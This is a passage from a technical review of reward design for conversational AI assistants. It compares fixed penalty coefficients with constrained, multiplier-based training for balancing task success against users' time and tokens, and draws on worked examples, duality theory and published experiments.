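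B can also be the best strategy under the success gate. If the time a strategy takes doesn't depend on whether it succeeds, the gated rewards are 0.50(1 − *w*) for A, 0.65(1 − 3*w*) for B and 0.90(1 − 5*w*) for C. B is best when *w* is between about 0.098 and 0.103. At *w* = 0.10, the reward is 0.455 for B and 0.450 for both A and C.

This happens because the gate is also a weighted sum, but with a different measure of effort. It counts only the minutes in successful conversations, which average 0.50 for A, 1.95 for B and 4.50 for C. By this measure, B is only just good enough to be selected. If it succeeded 64% of the time instead of 65%, no *w* would select it under the gate either. At *w* = 0.10, the gate scores B higher than the even mix of A and C, even though the mix takes the same average time and succeeds more often. A developer therefore cannot rely on a gate to find the best success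 rate within a limit on average time.

### What weighted sums can reach

On a graph of the three strategies' success against time, the strategy with the best weighted sum is the first point that a ruler with slope *w* touches when lowered from above. The ruler always touches A or C first, because B lies below the straight line between them. At three minutes, the line is at 0.70 and B is at 0.65.

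The outer boundary that the ruler can touch is the *convex envelope*. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, used this geometry to explain why weighted sums can fail to produce the whole trade-off curve. As *Proven Advantage of Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms* (2024) summarizes their result, no weight leads to solutions in the part of the curve that bends inward from the envelope. Searching over more values of *w* therefore won't find those solutions.

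Ramirez and colleagues give an example with a continuous range of choices, adapted from work by Degrave and Korshunova. We choose *x* between 0 and π/2 to minimize cos(x), subject to sin(x) ≤ ε, for some limit ε between 0 and 1. For our purposes, cos(x) can represent the failure rate and sin(x) the effort. Since cos(x) falls as *x* grows, the best choice is the largest *x* the limit allows. If ε is 0.5, the solution is x = arcsin(0.5), or about 0.52, where cos(x) is about 0.87.

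The weighted sum for this problem is cos(x) + w sin(x), which the developer tries to minimize. The outcome depends on *w* as follows:

- If *w* is below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where effort is 1, twice the limit.
- If *w* is above 1, the minimum is at x = 0, where effort is 0 and the failure rate is 1.
- If *w* is exactly 1, both ends are equally good and every point between them is worse.

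The multiplier associated with the constrained solution is ε/√(1 − ε²), or about 0.58 here, but minimizing the weighted sum with *w* set to this value doesn't give that solution. The sum is then 1.00 at x = 0, 0.58 at x = π/2 and 1.15 at the constrained solution, which is the highest and therefore worst value in the range. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) gives the general rule that on a trade-off curve of this shape, weighted sums find only the two extremes.

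This is the problem mentioned earlier that required PI control. Using PI control, Ramirez and colleagues recovered the constrained solution for every limit they tested, from 0.1 to 0.8. The changing coefficient pushes *x* back towards the limit from either side, which a fixed coefficient can't do.

### Why randomizing closes the gap

A theorem in reinforcement learning appears to contradict all this. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that constrained and weighted-sum formulations trace the same trade-off curve, even though the problem isn't convex in the policy.

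The *duality gap* is the difference between the *dual value* and the highest success rate that an allowed policy can achieve within the limit. We can calculate the dual value for the three strategies with an average limit of three minutes. For each penalty per minute λ, we take the highest value of s − λ(c − 3), where s is a strategy's success rate and c is its average time in minutes. A gives 0.50 + 2λ, B gives 0.65 and C gives 0.90 − 2λ. The largest of the three is smallest when λ is 0.10, where it equals 0.70. This is the dual value, and no policy within the limit can have a higher success rate.

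The other number is the best success rate of any policy within the limit. If the assistant must use the same strategy for everyone, the best rate is B's 0.65 and the gap is 0.05. If it may choose at random between A and C, the best rate is 0.70 and the gap is zero.

Paternain and colleagues proved that the gap is always zero under two conditions. All rewards must be bounded, and some policy must satisfy every limit with room to spare, as A does here. The theorem covers the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random. The proof has three steps:

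1. For each policy, calculate how often it takes each action in each situation, giving less weight to later steps. Expected success and expected effort are both weighted totals of these frequencies.
2. For any two policies, a third exists whose frequencies are any chosen average of theirs. Its success and effort are therefore the same average of theirs.
3. The best attainable success, plotted against the limit, can therefore never fall below a straight line between two of its points. A curve with this property has no inward bends for a weighted sum to miss.

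A language model already chooses its tokens at random, so it needs no special mechanism to produce such a mixture. It could open half its conversations with an answer and half with a question. After the first reply, the transcript shows which strategy it is following.

The two results concern different sets of solutions, so they do not conflict. A weighted sum can't reach points below the convex envelope, but a policy that may randomize never needs those points to satisfy an average limit, because a mixture does better. The cosine problem doesn't allow mixtures, because *x* is a single number. If we could set *x* to 0 half the time and π/2 half the time, the average effort would be 0.5 and the average failure rate would be 0.5, much better than the 0.87 of the constrained solution.

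The theorem also does not cover a limit that every conversation must meet. A mixture of A and C meets such a limit only in the half of conversations that use A. To apply the theorem, a developer would have to express the limit as an expected value, for example by requiring the expected overrun to be zero. No policy could then stay strictly below the limit, so one of the theorem's conditions would fail. The penalty on overruns still selects B in this example because a large enough finite coefficient happens to exist.

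### Why the right multiplier may not give the right policy

Even when the limit applies to the average, setting *w* to 0.10 is not enough to reproduce the constrained solution. At that value, A, C and every mixture of them score 0.40. An assistant that always uses C therefore scores the same as one that divides its users evenly between A and C, but conversations under C average five minutes. *Proven Advantage* describes the same difficulty for a problem whose trade-off curve is a straight line. If each weight returns only one solution, trying different weights will find at most three points on that line.

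Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), who had proved the zero-gap theorem two years earlier, examine this problem in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Their example is an agent that moves between a base and two posts. It must spend at least a third of its time at each post and as much of the rest as possible at the base. From the base it has to go to one of the posts, and from a post it can stay or return to the base. The solution is to choose between the two available moves with equal probability at every step, so that the agent spends a third of its time in each place.

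A weighted sum gives the agent 1 point for each step at the base and a chosen number of points for each step at a post. If both posts are worth less than 1, the agent returns to the base as often as it can and spends half its time there. If either is worth more than 1, the agent stays forever at the more valuable post. The correct multipliers make both posts worth exactly 1, but then all policies earn the same total, so maximizing it does not single out the right one.

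Calvo-Fullana and colleagues argue that such ties are probably widespread. The best policy for a constrained Markov decision process often has to randomize. At the right multiplier, that policy also maximizes the weighted sum. But maximizing the weighted sum is an ordinary, unconstrained problem, which always has at least one best policy that doesn't randomize, so the two policies tie.

These ties explain one kind of oscillation in primal-dual training. The assistant should always use C when λ is slightly below 0.10 and always use A when it is slightly above. The average over training can therefore be three minutes even if no version of the assistant averages three minutes. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues saw this in the monitoring problem, where the agent was still alternating between leaving a post at once and staying there after hundreds of thousands of training episodes. In one cycle, the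 multiplier passed the switching point after about 382,000 episodes and kept growing while the agent relearned the other policy. The agent changed its behaviour only after about 390,000 episodes.

A developer who stops training at an arbitrary moment could therefore release an assistant that questions everyone at length or one that never asks anything. There are several remedies:

- **Keep updating the multiplier after training.** Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give the policy the current multiplier as an input and train it for a range of values. In use, the multiplier continues to respond to the agent's behaviour. In a larger monitoring task with four regions, all 100 test runs met their requirements. An assistant built this way would switch between A and C as its running average drifted, so the service a user received would depend on how much time earlier users had spent.
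- **Save many versions and choose one at random for each conversation.** Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, note that standard guarantees for primal-dual methods apply to such a mixture. It requires storing every version, and any one of them may violate the limit badly.
- **Break the ties.** Lu and colleagues add a small reward for *entropy*, or unpredictability in the policy's choices, so that each multiplier has exactly one best policy.

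With an entropy reward, the best policy chooses each of the three strategies with a probability proportional to exp((s − w c)/τ), where τ is the weight on entropy. If w is 0.10 and τ is 0.02, it uses A and C 48% of the time each and B 4% of the time. Conversations average three minutes and 69.8% succeed, compared with 70% for the exact solution. A fixed coefficient can therefore very nearly reproduce the constrained solution, as long as the developer already knows the right value. The version of GRPO used in LACONIC includes a related term, a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which could break ties in a similar way.

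Lu and colleagues proved that their method produces a single final policy that nearly satisfies the limits. The number of training steps in their guarantee grows roughly as 1/ε^3.5, where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error takes about eleven times as many steps. Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, also regularize both the policy and the multiplier. In a synthetic test, their method was stable and oscillated less than the same method without regularization. These proofs cover much simpler policies than language models, and none of the experiments involved conversations.

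### Finite models and imperfect training

The zero-gap theorem assumes that any policy can be chosen, but a neural network can represent only some policies. Paternain and colleagues extended the result to networks that can closely approximate any policy. Let ε be the largest approximation error in any situation, measured by summing the differences in probability over all actions. The dual value then falls short of the ideal by at most a constant times ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, which gives less weight to later steps.

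They conclude that using a network causes almost no loss if ε is small. This is less reassuring for an assistant that earns a single reward at the end of a long conversation. If ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.99, then ε/(1 − γ) is 1. The bound multiplies this by a constant that is at least the largest possible reward for one step, which is 1 for a successful conversation. The bound therefore allows a loss as large as the value of complete success. The actual loss may be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

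Paternain and colleagues also assume that training comes within some distance δ of the best possible weighted sum for any multiplier. Their guarantee weakens by δ, and it concerns the dual value, so it doesn't ensure that the final policy meets the limit. They tested these effects in a small grid world where an agent had to reach a goal without using an unsafe bridge. The gap almost vanished when they found the best path exactly for each multiplier. The gap shrank more slowly when they made only one approximate policy update at a time. It grew when they forced the agent to treat neighbouring squares alike, and with the coarsest grouping the agent couldn't learn a successful policy.

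Language-model training may have a large δ. If the model has learned to ask several questions in every conversation, it rarely tries answering immediately and gets little evidence about how well that would work. GRPO also departs from the theorem because it divides by the standard deviation, so the policy updates no longer maximize the weighted sum that λ defines. Both problems also affect training with a fixed *w*, so they are not reasons to prefer it. But they mean a developer can't rely on the theorem to conclude that two training runs will produce the same assistant.

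The duality gap can be nonzero when a limit must hold across a range of possible environments. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example, in which the gap returns to zero if the range shrinks to a single environment. The original theorem therefore does not automatically apply to a developer who trains with a simulator but needs the limit to hold for many kinds of real users.

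### When the formulation changes the result

No value of *w* selects B because the returns to effort increase. The first two extra minutes add 15 percentage points of success, and the next two add 25. If B succeeded 75% of the time, these gains would be 25 and 15 points, and any *w* between 0.075 and 0.125 would select it. B would also be the best choice under a three-minute limit of either kind, since the mixture of A and C would still succeed only 70% of the time.

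The best available evidence from conversations points to diminishing returns on average. In the question-budget experiments by Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, raising the budget from one question to two brought less benefit per unit of attention than the first question had. Individual tasks could plausibly still have increasing returns when several details are useful only together. For example, an assistant that books a flight gains little from knowing the date without the destination. The averages also don't show the best that an assistant trained under a budget could do.

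Variation between requests also makes a fixed coefficient more useful. Suppose that C succeeds on 92% of one half of the requests and 88% of the other half, that the assistant can tell the halves apart, and that A and B are as before. With *w* at 0.10, C is the best strategy for the first half and A for the second. The assistant then averages three minutes and succeeds 71% of the time, which is the highest success rate possible under an average limit of three minutes. There are no ties, so it doesn't need to randomize. With many kinds of requests, the best strategy changes from C to A at a different value of *w* for each kind, so a developer can get close to almost any average by adjusting *w*.

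When the limit is an average over a varied set of requests, choosing between a fixed coefficient and a constraint is mainly a matter of convenience. A suitable *w* usually exists, and the constrained method has the advantage of searching for it during training. The choice affects what the assistant can achieve when the limit applies to every conversation and the returns to effort increase. No fixed penalty per minute will then produce B, so the developer has to penalize time over the limit or block it outright. The same is true of an average limit if the requests are much alike and the developer is unwilling to randomly give some users one minute of the assistant's time and others five.

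## How coefficients and budgets are chosen

Each of these objectives needs at least one penalty coefficient, budget or success floor that training cannot determine. Developers have copied these values from earlier work, fitted them to users' ratings, searched for them, or derived them from outside limits such as computing capacity.

### Convention and adjustment by hand

Most published coefficients come with little explanation. Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Real Users*, trained a spoken restaurant guide with the same reward as the Cambridge telephone service described earlier. They included the turn penalty to promote speed, but gave no reason for making a success worth 20 turns. Wu and colleagues justified the difference between their two token penalties but not the size of either.

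Keeping the customary values lets researchers compare systems trained on the same reward, but a penalty carried over from one task may not suit another. Searching for a laptop with 11 possible criteria can take many more turns than searching for a restaurant with three.

A developer can instead train the assistant, read some of its conversations, adjust the coefficient or budget, and train again. The chosen value may work only under the conditions in which it was tested. *Value of Information* (2026) describes an assistant that keeps asking questions until its stated confidence in its best action reaches a threshold. Someone has to tune that threshold by hand for each task and each penalty for asking.

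A number can also lose its meaning when researchers apply it to a different quantity. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues tested a filter that approved a question only if the answer was expected to raise the probability of the most likely interpretation of the user's needs by more than 0.27. They had taken 0.27 from a range of values for users' attention. In a check on three models, 82% of the best available questions cleared the threshold. Across all eight models, demand on users' attention was 4% higher with the filter than without it.

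### Fitting the weights to users' ratings

The best-known alternative to convention starts from what users say about conversations they have had. Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, proposed having people use several systems and rate their satisfaction, then running a linear regression of the ratings on measures of success and cost. The regression supplies the weights in this formula:

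performance = α N(κ) − Σ wᵢ N(cᵢ)

Here κ measures success by comparing the information the user and the system exchanged with what the task required. It is corrected for chance agreement, so 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Each cᵢ is a cost, such as the number of utterances. The function N subtracts a measure's average and divides by its standard deviation, which puts seconds, utterances and success on a common scale.

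Walker and colleagues illustrated the method with invented data for 16 users of two train timetable services. Service A confirmed each detail explicitly. It was more successful than service B, with an average κ of 0.83 against 0.66, but its users sat through 27 utterances of repairing misunderstandings, compared with about 10 for B. The regression gave:

performance = 0.40 N(κ) − 0.78 N(repairs)

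On this formula B did better, with an average of 0.44 against −0.44, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

Dividing each weight by the standard deviation of its measure, then taking the ratio of the results, gives an ordinary penalty coefficient. In the invented data, the standard deviations are about 0.35 for κ and 12.3 for repairs, so going from no success to complete success adds about 1.15 to performance, and each additional repair subtracts about 0.063. Dividing 0.063 by 1.15 gives a *w* of about 0.055 per repair, so a complete success is worth about 18 repairs.

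These weights come from people's reactions, unlike a conventional penalty. But they were fitted to conversations with existing systems and may not hold for the new system that training produces. In the example, the regression dropped the total number of utterances because it was almost redundant, having a correlation of 0.91 with repairs, so its omission doesn't show that users are indifferent to long conversations. An assistant trained on the fitted formula could eliminate repairs and add any number of other utterances without penalty, which would break the correlation that justified leaving length out.

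The regression also can't separate a cost's effect from the effects of whatever caused it. If difficult requests lead to both more repairs and lower satisfaction, the fitted weight for repairs includes some of the effect of difficulty. The formula assumes that success and costs add up independently. Walker and colleagues acknowledged that later evidence, such as what people are willing to pay, might contradict this assumption. They also warned against applying a fitted formula to other systems or tasks before testing which factors carry over.

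According to the *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019), researchers tested the method on the email service ELVIS, a voice-dialling service and a train timetable service, using a formula fitted on one to predict satisfaction with another. The predictions were much better for the timetable service than for voice dialling, and the method could not distinguish between groups of users.

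Success is also hard to measure. Su and colleagues point out that a developer can't calculate task completion for real users, whose goals are unknown, and that users' own ratings are inconsistent. The review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) reports that researchers now use PARADISE much less, mainly as a reference point for newer methods. PARADISE's basic idea would still be easy to apply. For example, the user study by Wu and colleagues collected session times and ratings of both the document and the interaction, and a regression on such data would give at least a first estimate of how much quality a minute is worth.

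### Searching over many weights

Without ratings, a developer can try a range of weights and compare the resulting assistants. Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues did this with a single policy in *Reward-Balancing for Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems using Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Their learning algorithm estimated the future reward of each possible action and took the weights on success and length as an extra input. They drew new random weights for every training conversation, so experience at one setting also improved the estimates at others.

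Ultes and colleagues applied the method to six search tasks, using a simulated user and a simulated speech recognizer that made errors. For each task they trained the policy on 3,000 conversations, tested it at nine weightings, and plotted success and conversation length against the weight on success. The success curves rose and then levelled off. For each task they picked a point by hand near the start of the plateau, but not right at its edge, in case the estimates were slightly wrong. They then rescaled the weights so that each turn again subtracted 1 point, and trained new policies on 4,000 conversations each. The table compares these new policies with ones trained on the customary success reward of 20.

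| Task | Search criteria | Chosen success reward | Success rate, customary → chosen | Turns, customary → chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge restaurants | 3 | 14 | 88.8% → 86.2% | 6.4 → 6.3 |
| Cambridge hotels | 5 | 30 | 75.1% → 79.8% | 8.1 → 8.2 |
| San Francisco restaurants | 6 | 47 | 62.4% → 65.7% | 8.5 → 9.1 |
| San Francisco hotels | 6 | 30 | 66.7% → 69.4% | 8.0 → 8.0 |
| Televisions | 6 | 30 | 75.7% → 80.5% | 7.4 → 7.4 |
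| Laptops | 11 | 47 | 44.6% → 54.6% | 7.5 → 8.7 |

The paper's text and its results table disagree about which San Francisco task received 47 and which 30; these values come from the table.

The search improved success on five tasks and lowered it on the sixth, Cambridge restaurants, where the curve from the shared policy was misleading. When Ultes and colleagues later trained a separate policy for each weighting, the new curves matched the shared policy's curves for almost every other task but not for this one. They suggest that a minimum weight on success would have prevented the mistake. Training the separate policies took 9,000 conversations per task, three times as many as the shared policy, and a finer grid of weights would have increased the difference.

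It is less clear that the search found better ratios of success reward to turn penalty. On the laptop task, under the customary reward of 20 per success minus 1 per turn, the policy trained with that reward averages 20 × 0.446 − 7.5 = 1.4, and the policy trained with a success reward of 47 averages 20 × 0.546 − 8.7 = 2.2. The second policy therefore scores higher even on the reward used to train the first. The same is true of the other four tasks that improved, though only barely for San Francisco restaurants. A larger success reward thus seems to have helped the algorithm learn, regardless of how heavily a turn should be penalized. A developer may need one coefficient for training and another for judging the result.

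The selection rule also doesn't account for how much users mind extra turns. It is based on finding a point near the plateau, where more weight on success stops producing more success, and users' preferences don't affect where that point falls.

### Converting a coefficient into minutes

A developer can check any coefficient by calculating how much effort would cancel one complete success. Wu and colleagues' penalty of 0.0005 per token for code and mathematics cancels a success at 2,000 tokens. If a token is about three quarters of a word and a person reads 250 words a minute, those tokens take six minutes to read, so the coefficient makes a working function worth six minutes of the user's reading time. Many programmers would say it is worth more, since fixing a faulty function can easily take longer.

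The table does the same for other rewards in use. The times per turn, token and question are assumed, so only large differences between the results are meaningful.

| Penalty | Effort that cancels one success | Assumed time | Implied value of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues, per turn | 20 turns | 15 seconds per spoken turn | 5 minutes |
| Wu and colleagues, code and mathematics | 2,000 tokens | 6 minutes per 2,000 tokens | 6 minutes |
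| Wu and colleagues, documents | 10,000 tokens | 6 minutes per 2,000 tokens | 30 minutes |
| Sun and colleagues, medium-effort questions | 10 questions | 30 seconds each | 5 minutes |
| Sun and colleagues, high-effort questions | 2 questions | 30 minutes each | 1 hour |
| Zeng and colleagues, coding turns | 1,200 turns | 30 seconds each | 10 hours |

The implied values range from five minutes to ten hours. Tasks differ in value, but finding and fixing a bug is not worth twelve times as much when the assistant asks hard questions as when it asks easier ones. Sun and colleagues' two penalties would imply the same value if a high-effort question took only five times as long as a medium-effort one. The value for Zeng and colleagues leaves out their penalty for length, but no plausible penalty for the words in a turn would reduce it from ten hours to a few minutes.

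Wu and colleagues penalize each token equally, whether the user reads it or writes it. Typing at 40 words a minute, a user needs about 38 minutes to write 2,000 tokens, six times as long as to read them. Valuing the user's time equally in both cases would require a penalty per token six times as high for writing.

For documents, half an hour looks reasonable, since participants in Wu and colleagues' study took 28.4 minutes on average, including breaks. But complete success there means reproducing a reference article exactly, and no model came near that. Training raised the similarity score by 4.6 points out of 100, which is worth 460 tokens under the coefficient, or less than a minute and a half of reading.

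None of these researchers asked users for the rate directly. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues define it as the reward a user would give up to avoid one unit of demand on their attention, but they chose the 3 points per unit in their main comparisons as an illustration, after evaluating the models. Their annotators judged only which of two conversations was more tiring, so their answers don't show how much success would make up for the difference. The number of questions was a weak guide to those judgements. When one conversation contained more questions, annotators found it more tiring overall in 62.5% of the answers in which they had a preference.

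A simple survey could come closer by offering people a choice between an assistant that succeeds 80% of the time after one question and another that succeeds 90% of the time after five. For someone who finds them equally good, four extra questions offset a gain of 10 percentage points in success, which gives a *w* of 0.025 per question. Repeating the choice with other numbers would show whether the rate is constant, as the weighted sum assumes.

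### Where budgets come from

Some budgets follow from limits that a developer can measure. A provider that can generate a billion tokens a day and expects 500,000 daily conversations has to keep the average at or below 2,000 tokens per conversation. If users will wait 20 seconds for a reply and the model writes 100 tokens a second, each reply can contain at most 2,000 tokens, including any hidden reasoning. Other people can check the figures behind either budget, which is rarely possible with a coefficient. However, a budget based on capacity may be larger than the task requires. If 1,200 tokens would be enough, a budget of 2,000 doesn't discourage the assistant from using the other 800.

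Tolerance for interruption is harder to measure. The question budgets that Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues tested were sensible for an experiment, but they weren't based on users' patience. On research tasks, the researchers stopped at eight questions because their computing power was limited. A developer can explain a budget of two questions more easily than a *w* of 0.05, but choosing either takes the same kind of judgement.

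To justify the choice, the developer also has to know how much the budget reduces task success. On telecom support tasks, raising GPT-6-Astra's budget from two questions to three added 5.9 points of reward out of 100 and only about 0.21 units to the average demand on users' attention, because few conversations needed the third question. Keeping the budget at two would give up about 28 points for each unit saved. Averaged over all eight models and four customer-service domains, the same step gained less than 2 points per unit. The telecom estimate is rough (the 95% interval for the gain is 1.8 to 10.3 points), but even the low end implies a rate several times the average. Two developers who both choose a budget of two questions may therefore be valuing their users' time very differently without knowing it.

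### Reading the exchange rate from a multiplier

A developer who trains with a multiplier can calculate the rate at the end of training. In the earlier notation, training penalizes each unit of effort by λ/B. Once the multiplier has settled at the correct solution, this penalty equals the extra success that one more unit of budget would allow.

The previous section's example shows why. Under an average limit of three minutes, dividing users evenly between the quick strategy A and the slower, more successful C gave a success rate of 70%. If the limit rises to 3.1 minutes, the assistant can use C for 52.5% of users, and its success rate rises to 71%. The extra tenth of a minute adds one percentage point, which is a rate of ten points per minute. This matches the penalty of 0.10 per minute at which A and C score equally. At this limit, the developer in effect values a success at ten minutes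 of the user's time.

The developer can then ask users whether they agree. If they are willing to spend 30 minutes to get the task done, that corresponds to a penalty of only 0.033 per minute, and the limit is too tight. If they value a success at only five minutes, the limit is too loose. A success floor needs no conversion, because when training minimizes minutes subject to a required success rate, the multiplier is already in minutes per success.

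How far a multiplier can be trusted depends on the training. A multiplier that is still oscillating should be averaged over many batches. A multiplier stuck at a ceiling, as LACONIC's can be, understates the penalty needed to meet the budget, and GRPO's normalization makes any multiplier a less reliable guide to the trade-offs the model learns. If a simulated user answers questions more helpfully than real people would, the multiplier overstates the value of asking a question.

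A hard limit on every conversation has no multiplier, but a developer can estimate the rate at which it trades reward against user effort by comparing neighbouring budgets. In Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues' customer-service results, a budget of two questions was the best single choice for users who would give up between about 1.8 and 3.3 points of reward to avoid one unit of demand on their attention. Having no limit was better for users below that range, and a budget of one question was better for users above it. Without a budget, each question demanded about 1.6 units of attention on average. If answering such a question takes half a minute, a developer who sets a budget of two for everyone is assuming that a completed task is worth roughly 10 to 18 minutes of answering questions.

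## How much learned behaviour changes when the number changes

Any method of choosing a coefficient or a budget is likely to give a value that is somewhat wrong. How much this matters depends on which number is wrong, and it is easy to confuse three of them:

- **The penalty coefficient, *w*.** An error does little harm if behaviour changes gradually with *w*, and a lot of harm if it changes abruptly.
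- **The budget, *B*.** Behaviour ought to change with the budget, since a developer who lowers a limit from three questions to two wants fewer questions. What matters is whether effort follows the budget predictably.
- **The multiplier's step size, η.** This controls how fast training adjusts λ. Ideally it has no effect on the finished model.

Most of the evidence comes from small classifiers and from language models that solve mathematics or coding problems alone. Only one of the experiments below involves conversations. Its agent serves simulated airline customers, and the penalty applies to the agent's reasoning, not the customer's effort. The closest evidence on user effort still comes from two studies. Ultes and colleagues searched over weights and found that success rose as its weight increased, then levelled off. Sun and colleagues compared their chosen penalties with no penalties.

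### Twenty coefficients and twenty step sizes

Ramirez and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate 400 points in a plane, half in each of two classes, a problem small enough to solve dozens of times. The classifier's average predicted probability of the first class must be at least 70%. An accurate classifier averages about 50%, so meeting the requirement reduces accuracy.

The classifier was trained with 20 fixed coefficients: zero, and 19 values from 0.0001 to 100, each about 2.15 times the last. The same 20 values then served as step sizes for a multiplier. The table shows some of the results.

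| Value | As a coefficient: average probability | As a coefficient: accuracy | As a step size: average probability | As a step size: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50.0% | 99.8% | 59.6% | 96.3% |
| 0.00215 | 50.0% | 99.8% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| 0.1 | 50.2% | 99.8% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| 1 | 54.2% | 99.5% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| 2.15 | 75.0% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| 4.6 | 88.9% | 50.3% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
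| 100 | 99.5% | 50.0% | 70.0% | 84.3% |

None of the 20 coefficients brought the classifier within one percentage point of the target, while 15 of the 20 step sizes did. Raising the coefficient from 0.0001 to 0.46 had almost no effect. As it rose from 1 to 4.6, the classifier went from being almost unaffected by the requirement to being no more accurate than a coin toss.

Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer grid might well contain a suitable coefficient between 1 and 2.15. The multiplier settled at about 1.83 in their successful runs, so that is a reasonable place to search. But if the probability rises evenly between 1 and 2.15, a developer would have to set the coefficient to within about 3% of the right value to land within one point of the target.

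The comparison favours the multiplier in one respect, because only the runs with a multiplier were given the 70% target. If the developer had mistakenly asked for 75%, the multiplier would presumably have produced 75% just as reliably, so its insensitivity to the step size doesn't protect against a badly chosen limit.

The five unsuccessful step sizes were zero, which keeps the multiplier at zero, and the four smallest positive values, which raised it too slowly. The classifier starts 20 points short of the target, so with a step size of 0.0001, 10,000 updates can raise the multiplier by at most about 0.0001 × 0.2 × 10,000 = 0.2, far below 1.83. The smallest workable step size therefore depends on the length of training. A language model may get only 300 updates, and if its answers stay 50% over budget throughout, a step size of 0.001 raises λ to only 0.15.

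### Seven runs to reach one level

Finding a coefficient can also take a lot of computation even when behaviour changes smoothly. Ramirez and colleagues trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits while keeping at most half of its connections. They started with one coefficient that was too low and one that was too high, then repeatedly tried the geometric mean of the closest coefficients on either side of the target.

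| Run | Coefficient | Connections kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% |
| 3 | 0.032 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

The search stopped at the seventh run because the result was within one percentage point of the target. Seven runs at about eight minutes each would take nearly an hour, while a multiplier can reach the target level in a single run.

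Increasing the coefficient a thousandfold gradually reduced the share of connections kept from 84.5% to 25.3%, so a roughly correct coefficient gives a network of about the right size. The search was necessary only because the size limit was firm, and a developer with only a soft preference for a smaller network could have stopped at the fourth run. The wrong coefficients also did no visible damage to the main task. Accuracy on the training data was 99.97% in both of the first two runs, although Ramirez and colleagues say that removing too many connections hurts performance.

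### Three sweeps with a language model

LACONIC provides the best comparison for language models, because Liu, Zhao and colleagues varied the budget, the step size and a fixed coefficient in separate experiments. All three experiments trained DeepScaleR-1.5B, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, on about 40,000 mathematics problems, mostly from competitions. The table gives average accuracy and response length on four test sets: AIME 2024, MATH, Minerva and OlympiadBench.

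| What varied | Setting | Accuracy (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 51.06 | 5,176 |
| Budget | 2,000 tokens | 50.28 | 2,462 |
| | 1,750 tokens | 49.11 | 2,410 |
| | 1,500 tokens | 48.33 | 2,119 |
| | 1,000 tokens | 47.05 | 1,643 |
| Step size, with a budget of 1,500 | 0.001 | 47.64 | 2,055 |
| | 0.002 | 48.33 | 2,119 |
| | 0.01 | 48.18 | 2,123 |
| Fixed coefficient on tokens beyond 1,000 | 0 | 48.40 | 3,484 |
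| | 0.001 | 46.76 | 3,396 |
| | 0.01 | 45.58 | 2,897 |
| | 0.05 | 41.53 | 1,528 |

Increasing the step size tenfold changed the average length by about 3% and accuracy by less than one point. At the largest step size, halving the ceiling on λ from 0.3 to 0.15 also made little difference. Raising the fixed coefficient from 0.01 to 0.05 had a much larger effect, cutting the length almost in half and lowering accuracy by four points.

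The most informative comparison is between the last row and the 1,000-token budget, because both runs measured excess length from 1,000 tokens. Answers were of similar length, but accuracy was 47.05% with the adaptive multiplier and 41.53% with the fixed coefficient. A fixed coefficient between 0.01 and 0.05 might have matched the adaptive run's 1,643 tokens, but interpolating between the runs at those two values suggests an accuracy of about 42%, still five points lower. In this case, the fixed coefficient seems to have a disadvantage beyond the difficulty of finding the right value.

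One possible reason is that the multiplier can rise while answers are too long and return to zero once their average length is within the budget, after which training rewards only correctness. A fixed coefficient continues to penalize length. Switching the penalty off may matter more than reducing it, since GRPO's normalization can cancel the effect of a smaller coefficient. The experiment doesn't test this explanation separately, and it covers only one model and one budget.

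The smallest coefficient, 0.001, also had a larger effect than its size would suggest. It reduces the reward for even a 4,000-token answer by only 0.003, so a model that maximized the reward exactly would give up at most 0.3 percentage points of accuracy on the training problems to save tokens. But measured accuracy on the test sets fell by 1.6 points. This could be due to chance or to the normalization, as with the small turn penalty that Zeng and colleagues used.

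### Lengths in training and in testing

In the budget sweep, lowering the budget shortened answers, but less than proportionally. Halving the budget from 2,000 tokens to 1,000 shortened test answers by only a third, so the average overrun grew from 23% of the budget to 64%.

During training, Liu, Zhao and colleagues saw the average fall below the budget quickly and then stay near it. The test conditions differed in two ways:

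- **The problems.** The test average gives each of the four sets equal weight, so a hard set with few questions, such as AIME, can raise it a great deal.
- **The maximum length.** Training cut answers off at about 4,000 tokens, while testing allowed 32,000.

Suppose 95 of 100 answers take 1,800 tokens and the other five would run to 20,000. Training cuts those five off at the maximum of 4,000, so the average is 1,910 tokens and λ falls. In testing, without that limit, the same model averages 2,710.

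The gap between the token budget and average output length also depends on the model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, from which DeepScaleR was developed, averaged 2,914 tokens after training with a budget of 1,500. Qwen3-8B, a larger model, averaged 1,096 with a budget of 1,000.

A developer who needs DeepScaleR to average 2,000 tokens on these tests would have to set a budget of around 1,400. The developer would have to find that number by training, testing and adjusting, which is the kind of search a budget was meant to avoid. Still, this search should be easier than one over coefficients, because the developer can see that the result is 23% too long and has a reasonable idea of how far to lower the budget.

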